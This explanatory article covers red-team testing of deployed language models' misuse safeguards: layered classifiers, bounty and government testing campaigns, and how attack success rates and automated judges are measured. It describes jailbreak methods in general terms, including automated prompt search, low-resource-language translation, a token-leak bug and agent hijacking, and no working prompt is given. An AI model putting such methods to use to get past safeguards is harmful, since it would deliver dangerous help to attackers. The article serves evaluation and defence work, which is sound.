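# Jailbreaks in Red-Team Tests of Deployed Language Models, and Why One Successful Prompt Matters

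## What are a language model's safeguards, and what counts as bypassing them?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The strongest ones also run software, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of those abilities are dangerous if misused. Developers therefore add safeguards to keep users from getting harmful output. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past those safeguards. Developers and outside testers search for jailbreaks before and after a release, work known as red-teaming.

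OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in April 2026, states that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found one method that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. How worrying this is depends on which safeguards were in place during the test and what OpenAI had chosen to forbid.

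UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers often use the word more broadly to include account bans and rules about who may use which version of a model. The broader sense is more useful because an attacker has to get past those measures too.

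### A malicious request inside GPT-5.6

OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes their safeguards layer by layer. Suppose a user asks Sol to write ransomware, a program that locks victims' files until they pay.

The first safeguard is the model's own refusal training. OpenAI trained all three models to resist jailbreaks and not to produce biological, chemical or cyber content that violates its policies. A blunt request for ransomware will probably fail at this stage, since Sol followed the policy 98.1% of the time on hard cyber test cases taken from real traffic. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for a successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore doesn't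 rely on refusals alone.

The other technical layers are classifiers, separate automated systems that check requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a response. A fast topic classifier scans every conversation and sorts it into cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or neither, without judging whether it is harmful. A student's homework question about encryption and the request for ransomware could both set it off and go on to a slower check. The obvious reason for this arrangement is to save computation, since checking every message carefully would require much more of it. Such savings matter to people who build these systems, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences of this kind, reports a 40-fold saving in computation over an earlier design as one of its main results.

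While Sol is writing an answer, activation classifiers monitor its activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from text to choose each next word. The classifiers check for patterns that tend to come before harmful content. If they detect one, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, and the answer then either resumes or ends. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, and at launch only Sol and Terra had them. They are presumably useful because an attacker can disguise the wording of a request more easily than its effect on the model's internal state.

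The slower check is a second language model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It is trained to identify which category in a written list of threats a response falls under, if any, and to block high-risk responses. It also enforces some limits that go beyond the refusals OpenAI trained into the main model. Together with the topic classifier, it caught 80.6% of the cyber items and 94.8% of the biological items in a test set. The set was deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday traffic.

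Account-level enforcement is based on a user's pattern of behaviour across conversations, while the other layers mostly cover one conversation at a time. An account that crosses certain risk thresholds goes to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, move it to stricter blocking, limit its access to cyber capabilities, or ban it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together (an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw) can trigger this process. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can also refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

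Vetted access loosens the limits for people who can show that they need it. Security professionals can verify their identity, or their employer can apply on behalf of a team, to get help that the system would otherwise block. Their use is still monitored, and the highest-risk categories stay closed to them too. OpenAI runs this under a programme called Daybreak, whose more permissive tier offers specially trained models. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to refuse certain risky tasks less often. Its successor, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, followed in November 2026.

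OpenAI has kept this general design for its newer models, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, still calls it "defense in depth". A jailbreak of the whole system must get past every layer that applies to the attacker's account.

### The vocabulary of a test

As a harmless example, a bookshop might have a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel.

The bookshop hires people to make the chatbot spoil endings. They are its **red team**, people or automated systems that attack with permission in order to find weaknesses. They work from fifty prepared questions, each asking who committed the murder in a particular novel. Each question is a **malicious query**, a request that the safeguards ought to block. To mark the answers, they need a **rubric**, written criteria for when an answer counts as a success for the attacker. Naming the murderer obviously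 counts, while "someone who was in the house that night" probably shouldn't. Hints that would let an attentive reader work out the murderer are harder to classify, so the rubric has to cover them in advance or two markers may disagree.

If one of the testers finds a way of asking that makes the chatbot name the murderer, that is a jailbreak. It is a **narrow jailbreak** if it works for one novel and fails on the other forty-nine. If the tester can get the ending of book after book by changing only the title, it is a **universal jailbreak**. OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each.

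Tests differ in how many requests count as "many". For GPT-5.6, OpenAI asked its private red-teaming firms for forbidden output on "multiple examples", as a first filter before longer tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a much stricter test, which required answers to all eight target queries, each about as detailed as an undefended model would give. None of the testers' attacks met that standard, but some might well have passed OpenAI's first filter. The number of requests a jailbreak unlocks (its breadth) is also separate from how much dangerous capability it unlocks on any one of them (its depth).

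Definitions of "jailbreak" vary. Some cover any prompt that aims to get past safeguards, whether or not it works. OpenAI's model-level tests for GPT-5.6 use the term for prompts aimed at refusal training, so a prompt that gets past the model but not the safety reasoner can count as a successful jailbreak in one table and a failed attack in another. Some things that people call jailbreaks have little to do with serious harm. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not treat extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) as a cybersecurity risk to prevent, and it publishes those prompts itself.

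### What did the testers actually test?

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how two true statements about the same model can seem to contradict each other. It describes an independent assessment of biological risk in an OpenAI model released on November 17. In one test, an AI agent has to get around the screening that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The evaluators ran this test on several versions of the model and recorded how often each refused.

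| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards at all | 0% |
| Biological classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Take the early version with its classifiers off, and compare it with the versions that had full production safeguards. The 2.1% describes the bare model, with only its refusal training to protect it; the 100% describes the whole system. Anyone who saw only the low figure would think the model was wide open, while anyone who saw only the high one would miss that a single layer was doing nearly all the work. SecureBio thought the weak inner layer mattered even though nothing got through in production, because an attacker might jailbreak the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer. (The 2.1% doesn't mean that the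 other 97.9% of answers were fully harmful, either. In some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then carried on helping, though SecureBio warned that this help could carry over to harmful inputs.)

A jailbreak can also get past a model's refusals without getting past the system's other safeguards. Expert red-teamers testing GPT-5.5's biological safeguards broke the model's refusals through sustained effort. OpenAI reported that its safety reasoner still identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and that the launch configuration blocked the severe ones OpenAI had verified.

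Testing the version with no biological safeguards shows what the model can do. Its score of 69.8% on the screening test measures how much capability the safeguards need to restrain, but not whether the safeguards work. Refusals can hide capability, so SecureBio excluded refused answers from its scores on knowledge questions. Similarly, OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra at writing exploits show the model as vetted defenders get it, with fewer restrictions than an ordinary user would have met. Conversely, a perfect refusal rate means little if the model couldn't have done the task anyway.

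A test result also depends on when the test was run. SecureBio got access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. By November 6 it had updated versions, and the one with its classifiers off now refused every request. The 2.1% was a valid result for a version that OpenAI changed before release. Testers don't always get to check the replacement. After UK AISI broke the GPT-5.5 cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but UK AISI couldn't verify that the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

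Safeguards continue to change after launch, and the changes don't always make a system stronger. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks worsen. Such changes are a good reason to test safeguards at more than one point, and UK AISI has evaluated them both before and after deployment.

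### Who decides what is harmful?

Unlike in the bookshop, it is often unclear in cybersecurity which answers are forbidden, because much of the field is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both attackers and defenders. Say a user pastes in ten thousand lines of code and asks the model to find the security holes. The user may maintain the program and want to fix it, or may be planning to break into the companies that run it. The request and the correct answer can be identical in both cases. Anthropic writes, "What separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context", meaning who is doing the work and with whose authorisation, neither of which a model can usually verify.

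So the developer has to draw a line somewhere and accept errors on both sides of it. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power plant, where the help to attackers far outweighs the help to defenders.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or penetration testing (an authorised break-in to see whether it can be done). Professionals do this work every day, and Anthropic expects to block it anyway until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
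- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic means to allow much of this but still blocks a large share, as part of a "safety margin" that it enlarged for Fable 5.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging, or taking malware apart to see how it works.

These are judgements, and Anthropic is fairly open about that. It prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, because they are so common in real attacks. The rule on finding vulnerabilities depends on other companies' products: Fable 5 may find only flaws that other widely available models can also find. The same answer could therefore move from forbidden to allowed because a competitor released a better model.

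OpenAI separates permitted from forbidden use by scale and autonomy. Its policy for GPT-5.6 lets a person use the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, but forbids long autonomous campaigns that search for flaws and chain exploits against other people's live systems. Before the GPT-5.5 release, outside advisers had told the company that much authorised research should stay available if it was limited to software the user owns, open-source code or a lab, and produced defensive results such as tested patches. OpenAI estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but concedes that they also get in the way of harmless users, whom it offers a retry on a less capable model.

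Because the rubric reflects the developer's rules, a recorded success shows that a response broke those rules, but not how dangerous the response was. A prompt that gets Fable 5 to scan a public website may have bypassed a classifier, but Anthropic doesn't regard that category of output as highly concerning. A working exploit is far more serious, though whether it counts as a safeguard failure can depend on the customer. It would count as one on Fable 5, but not if one of OpenAI's specialised cyber models wrote it for a vetted researcher testing a system with permission, since that is the service the model is offered for.

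## How is a red-team campaign against production safeguards run?

Before anyone types a prompt, the organisers decide which kind of attacker they are worried about, which questions will represent that attacker's goals, how to mark the answers, who will do the attacking, how much those people may see and how long they get. Afterwards they decide which findings count, fix the safeguards and test again. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the result.

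### The threat, the questions and the marking

A campaign starts with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the model and what they would need from it. When Anthropic's researchers tested their first classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, they had a novice in mind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice can't check scientific claims and needs detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. A jailbreak that unlocks one answer leaves the novice stuck at the next step. OpenAI similarly reasons that useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that needing a new jailbreak for each turn would steeply increase the effort required. Both companies therefore asked their testers to look for universal jailbreaks.

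That leaves out attackers who are already competent and lack only one piece of what they need. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed with Anthropic's test for roughly this reason, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. OpenAI has since moved slightly toward his view. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company still prioritizes reusable attacks but also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

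Next, the organisers choose the questions. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions of widely varying difficulty. More than thirty of the submitted reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest. The same classifiers would have looked weak if all ten questions had been like the easiest, and excellent if they had all been like the hardest. The researchers advise choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

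Who writes the questions also matters. A developer who writes all of them will mostly find failures it has already thought of, so outside authors are useful. OpenAI supplied the cyber queries on which UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards. In the biological campaigns for the same model, OpenAI wrote some of the prompts and rubrics, while other tests used rubrics that experts developed and mapped to the company's list of threats.

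The difficulty also depends on how many questions the prompt must work on. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions on forbidden biological and chemical topics. The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same sum for a prompt that got answers to five questions, which is easier, other things being equal.

The next step is to grade the answers. Anthropic's researchers built a rubric for each forbidden question by putting it to a model without safeguards several times and having a language model pick out the points that kept recurring. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the tester's answer. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. For example, if the unguarded model averaged ten points out of twelve, five were enough.

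A rubric like this measures how closely an answer resembles the unguarded model's answer, which is only a proxy for how useful it would be. Testers noticed this, and some reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, while others got the model to write at such length that it mentioned many of the right things. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring testers had mainly exploited the marking, and that many of their answers were scored as much more useful than they were. Marking can also err in the other direction. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran soon afterwards, the automated grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, though Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

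### The testers, their access and their hours

In the private bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 were active. Participants counted as active if they sent at least fifteen queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. They ranged from professors and professional red-teamers to motivated newcomers. If a group like this finds nothing, that may be partly because of who took part.

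Skill at jailbreaking is hard to predict from a CV. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer in Gray Swan's original public contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. Campaigns may therefore be getting harder to staff as the models become more dangerous.

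The organisers also choose which system the testers attack. Anthropic's private bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. That refusal rate is too high for a commercial product, so the prototype's resistance to attack is weak evidence about how well a usable product would resist. The payment rules also gave testers little reason to keep improving an attack once it produced an answer half as detailed as the unguarded model's, because that was enough to earn the reward.

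Testers' effort is hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues divided their usage logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each tester was active, and adjusted the total using testers' own reports of their hours. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary reflects the low end of that range, which is sensible because testers may exaggerate their hours.

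### After a tester reports a success

Organisers decide which reports are serious, and their decisions can remove a finding from the headline result. One report in Anthropic's private bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let the system send the tester up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged harmful text. They did not count it, because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifier alone, but a campaign testing a whole product should count it, because an attacker would still have received the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* treats reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for this reason.

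Organisers can fix the safeguards while testing continues or leave them unchanged until the end. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the public challenge, so the result describes one particular system. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards between May and August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this process produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It probably led to better safeguards than testing an unchanged system would have, but the results are harder to summarise because most of the successful attacks were against versions that OpenAI then changed.

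A retest that only replays the attack that prompted the fix is easy to pass and can make safeguards look better than they are. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them, and searched for new techniques. Neither the old cyber attacks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. But the search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI had to add further mitigations.

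### Anthropic's protocol and its results

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) follows the earlier method with a few changes. Testers received access to the guarded model and had to develop one strategy that would work on eight CBRN questions. They submitted their attacks with an estimate of how long each had taken. As before, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least 50% of the unguarded model's score. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

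Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and made about 198,000 attempts. That is nearly two attempts a minute, so they presumably used scripts for many of them. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model.

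The researchers had put three earlier designs through similar campaigns:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the answer alongside the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
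| Production version, which also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last row depends on a single event. If the production version were exactly as easy to break as the oldest design, a split at least this favourable would still occur by chance about one time in seven. That calculation also treats every attempt as independent, although one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.

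Anthropic also changed the test before the third campaign in the table. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The practice material should have made testers more effective, but the new pay scale may have discouraged some of them from reporting attacks that answered six of the eight questions, which the table counts, and it isn't clear which effect was larger.

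*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that no bounty participant found an attack that got the third design to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty alone would have made the system look more robust than it was.

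Anthropic ran its first public challenge in February 2025. For a week, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out everyone who failed it. Only four participants cleared all eight levels, on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It considered another's attack borderline because it needed parts of the final answer fed into it and substantial changes for some other questions. The four shared $55,000.

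If Anthropic had stopped the challenge at 1,736 hours, the total testing time for the 2026 production system, it would probably have announced that nobody had got through. At an even pace, the challenge would have reached that total on its fourth day. The newer classifiers may well be much stronger, and their testers faced different questions under different rules, so the comparison doesn't show that another 2,000 hours would have broken them. But a report that testers found no universal jailbreak means little without the number of hours they spent looking, and even that number doesn't account for differences in their skill and motivation.

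### OpenAI's campaigns for GPT-5.6

Anthropic's campaigns resemble experiments, with a fixed scoring rule and a final count. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 was closer to a search for gaps in the safeguards before launch. Four private red-teaming organisations got access on June 3, 2026, five weeks before the release. They attacked through an interface that behaved like the real product but also showed the classifiers' labels in real time and the safety reasoner's chain of thought, the text in which it works through its verdict.

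The first filter checked whether an attack produced forbidden output on several examples, using separate rubrics for cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI then tried the promising attacks on longer benchmarks such as CyberGym and ExploitBench, where a model works through a cybersecurity task over many steps. It gave these longer attacks the highest priority because, under its threat model, serious cyber misuse takes sustained work. This process can miss an attack that unlocks one very dangerous answer, because such an attack may never pass the first filter.

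OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of the private organisations' findings before launch, but it does not say how many findings there were or how many hours the testers spent. Mitigating them did not eliminate every jailbreak, since UK AISI, which tested the same safeguards separately, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round.

Alongside the human testers, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A single Nvidia A100 chip would have needed about eighty years to do the same work. Some searches repeatedly adjusted a prompt to raise its score. Others trained an attacking model through reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks, or used extra computation to generate and test candidates. OpenAI used CyberGym to check whether the best attack worked on many different tasks and whether it made the model less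 capable, then adjusted the safeguards in response.

GPU hours are a poor measure of how thorough a search was. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the earlier total. But that figure excludes the computation used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computation. We therefore can't tell from the two totals which model got the harder test.

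Human testers from four private organisations found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. This looks better than the GPT-5.6 result, but the test conditions were different. To qualify, an attack on Astra had to unlock more of what the policies forbid, and OpenAI then assessed how much of the model's ability remained. Testers could see blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards, but OpenAI does not mention showing them the monitor's reasoning, which it had shown to GPT-5.6 testers. I expect both changes to reduce the number of qualifying jailbreaks, even if the safeguards were no stronger.

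### Why do testers see more than attackers?

A tester with grey-box access, meaning partial inside information, can see which safeguard layer blocked a request and why, then adjust the next attempt. An ordinary attacker usually learns little more than that the request failed. Developers give testers this access to partly offset their time limit, since a campaign lasts a few weeks while attackers can work on a released model for as long as it stays available.

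UK AISI had an unusual amount of access in 2025. For the work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, model versions without some of their guardrails, the company's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's chain of thought. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Bans might have locked testers out for much of the campaign, and UK AISI would then have learned little about the other safeguards.

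The hours testers need to succeed under these conditions understate the work an outsider would face, as OpenAI argues about the 2025 collaboration. By the end of the fastest period of testing and fixing, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing them. A malicious user who did the same would probably have attracted attention and lost their account.

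That safeguard protects best against a person who develops an attack alone on one account. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who spread their work over several accounts, and anyone who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else can skip the development and most of the flags it would have raised. Grey-box access therefore distorts estimates of how hard a jailbreak is to find more than it distorts estimates of how much harm the jailbreak could do afterwards.

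When testers with grey-box access fail to break the safeguards, the result is more reassuring than when testers without inside knowledge of the system fail. It would be more reassuring still if the testers had also been experts with plenty of time, so access, skill and hours have to be considered together.

Anthropic's public challenge gave testers a different advantage. Testers learned from its grader almost at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. This matters less in cybersecurity, where an attacker with a copy of the target software can quickly test an exploit by running it.

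### What is each kind of tester good at finding?

Government institutes can combine jailbreaking skill with subject expertise and unusually deep access, and they have been good at finding faults between components. UK AISI discovered configurations in which malicious content could enter or leave OpenAI's systems without triggering moderation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI at first thought the vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to create an attack that worked about half the time. A test of the classifiers alone would have missed the problem, which OpenAI fixed within one business day.

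The private firms that test for OpenAI return launch after launch, so they already know its policies and can start work immediately. This makes them well suited to checking whether an old vulnerability has returned in a new model, but their familiarity could also lead them to keep trying the same kinds of attack. On Astra, OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks while the four firms found none that qualified, although the two efforts may not have applied the same standard.

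A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report, which attracts a variety of attackers. It is the most likely way to find someone else like the lawyer from Melbourne. But participants work to the terms of the prize, as Anthropic's testers did when they exploited the rubric. The terms can also be very narrow. The GPT-5.5 bounty required a single prompt that would get the model to answer every question from a fresh chat without triggering moderation, which rules out attackers who use several prompts. The earlier GPT-5 bounty had set aside $10,000 for a team that got answers to all ten questions using several prompts.

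Bounties are also becoming less open. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants go through selection and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers alongside its public ones, sometimes using models without guardrails, and admits only vetted testers to the private contests. Developers have good reason to want to know who is attacking their biological safeguards, but selection removes some of the variety among testers that makes a bounty worth running.

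Automated search is best at volume. It can replay every known attack on each new version, try thousands of variations and continue after release, as OpenAI's does. But it can only improve what its scoring system measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may end up with safeguards fitted to those tests, and it recommends regular human red-teaming as well. The experts who broke the paper's two-stage system also used automated tools, so human and automated testing partly overlap.

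## How is an attack success rate calculated, and when can two be compared?

Researchers usually report the results of a red-team campaign as an attack success rate, the share of tests in which the attack drew a response judged harmful. The people running the tests choose what counts as one test, how many tries it includes and who judges harm. Each of these choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

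### What counts as one test?

Suppose a tester uses one phrasing to ask the bookshop's chatbot for the endings of fifty novels, ten times each. Forty of the 500 attempts succeed, and these successes come from fifteen novels. The chatbot spoils four novels on the first try, including one that it spoils all ten times. The tester also tries four other phrasings, and none of them work.

| What the tester counts | Rate |
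|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 40 of 500, or 8% |
| Novels spoiled on the first try | 4 of 50, or 8% |
| Novels spoiled at least once in ten tries | 15 of 50, or 30% |
| Novels spoiled on every try | 1 of 50, or 2% |
| Phrasings that ever worked | 1 of 5, or 20% |

All of these figures are correct. Research papers commonly report the 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. It is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs an answer once and can ignore the failures. An attacker who needs dependable help throughout a long job cares more about the 2%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a strict rule of this kind, counting a request only if every attempt on it succeeds. Under that rule, an attack that works nine times in ten on each request scores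 about 35% over ten tries, and lower with more tries.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), shows how much an attack success rate depends on the denominator. Franco ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests, and confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from one of them, Opus 4.8. Dividing by all 66,954 attempts gives a rate of 2.0%, but most of those attempts used fixed disguises for the request, which almost never worked. On the two types of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 5.76%. The rate per request is higher still, since the strongest attack alone succeeded on 8.5% of the requests, and all the attacks together succeeded on at most 16.8%.

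The meaning of "attempt" also varies here. For the strongest attack, one attempt was an entire automated search, in which an attacking model tried several prompts and revised them based on the replies.

### How do repeated attempts change the rate?

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

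1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 400. The attack is the same in both cases, and the increase comes entirely from the extra attempts.

This formula works for a single request. It goes wrong when someone applies it to an average over many requests and some are much harder than others. Here are three sets of 100 requests, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

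| Where the 1% average comes from | Requests broken within 100 attempts each |
|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 63% |
| Ten requests have a 10% chance, ninety have none | 10% |
| One request always works, ninety-nine never do | 1% |

The formula predicts 63% for all three. When requests differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula always overestimates the result. A low success rate on the first attempt could therefore come from a system that a patient attacker will eventually break on most requests, or from one that consistently fails on only a few.

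To tell these apart, a tester has to repeat each request and see how the successes are distributed across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a beta distribution to the requests' success probabilities. Under this fit, when the number of attempts per request, N, is large, the share of requests on which every attempt has failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The fitted number α is small when many requests have a success probability near zero. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 40% of requests after 100 attempts each. After 1,000 attempts each, that would rise to about 76% if α is 0.4, but only to about 52% if α is 0.1.

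Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. This could save a developer a lot of testing, though the fitted numbers apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher rate by the fifteenth.

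It is unfair to compare attacks that had different numbers of tries, but researchers do it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison on a Llama 2 model in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack's score came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older attack's score from a single response. They also sent the plain requests from a different study, with no jailbreak added, 50 times each to a small Llama 2 model set to give unusually random answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The two figures come from different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may have come from repeated tries.

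The formula is also only a rough guide to attacks on a deployed product. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than one making independent attempts, and an attacker whose account gets banned may never reach the hundredth attempt.

### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers usually leave the marking to an automated judge, often a classifier or a language model with written instructions. A judge can miss harmful answers and can flag harmless ones. The rate it reports is

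(share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it flags × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can produce different attack success rates for them, even when the true rates are equal. Suppose both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. If it catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%.

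Wrongly flagged answers distort the attack success rate most when a system is well defended. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that catches 90% of them and flags 2% of the rest will report a success rate of about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the answers it flags will be harmless.

Real judges can be much worse than that. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. A specialised classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of those it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time.

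The choice of judge can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A simple check for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. A language model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers examined 50 of the attack's answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which doesn't refuse the request but doesn't help with it either.

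Judges disagree less when the responses are more ordinary, but they can still disagree about most of the harmful ones. In a November study, *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 2,080 responses from two attacks on two Llama models and had the same eight judges assess them all. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks. By those labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on one model and 5.0% on the other, while the judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed that the attack had failed in 918 of the responses and succeeded in ten. They split over the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had labelled harmful.

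Two of those judges gave opposite results on which model was weaker. One missed many of the newer model's fake news stories and reviews, and the other flagged its refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels showed little difference between the models, though they reflect one person's view of what is harmful. Few papers give readers enough information to spot such problems. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

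A judge's false positives inflate the attack success rate more when the attacker can try each request repeatedly. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 50 tries per request will produce a measured success rate of about 39.5%, even if every answer was harmless.

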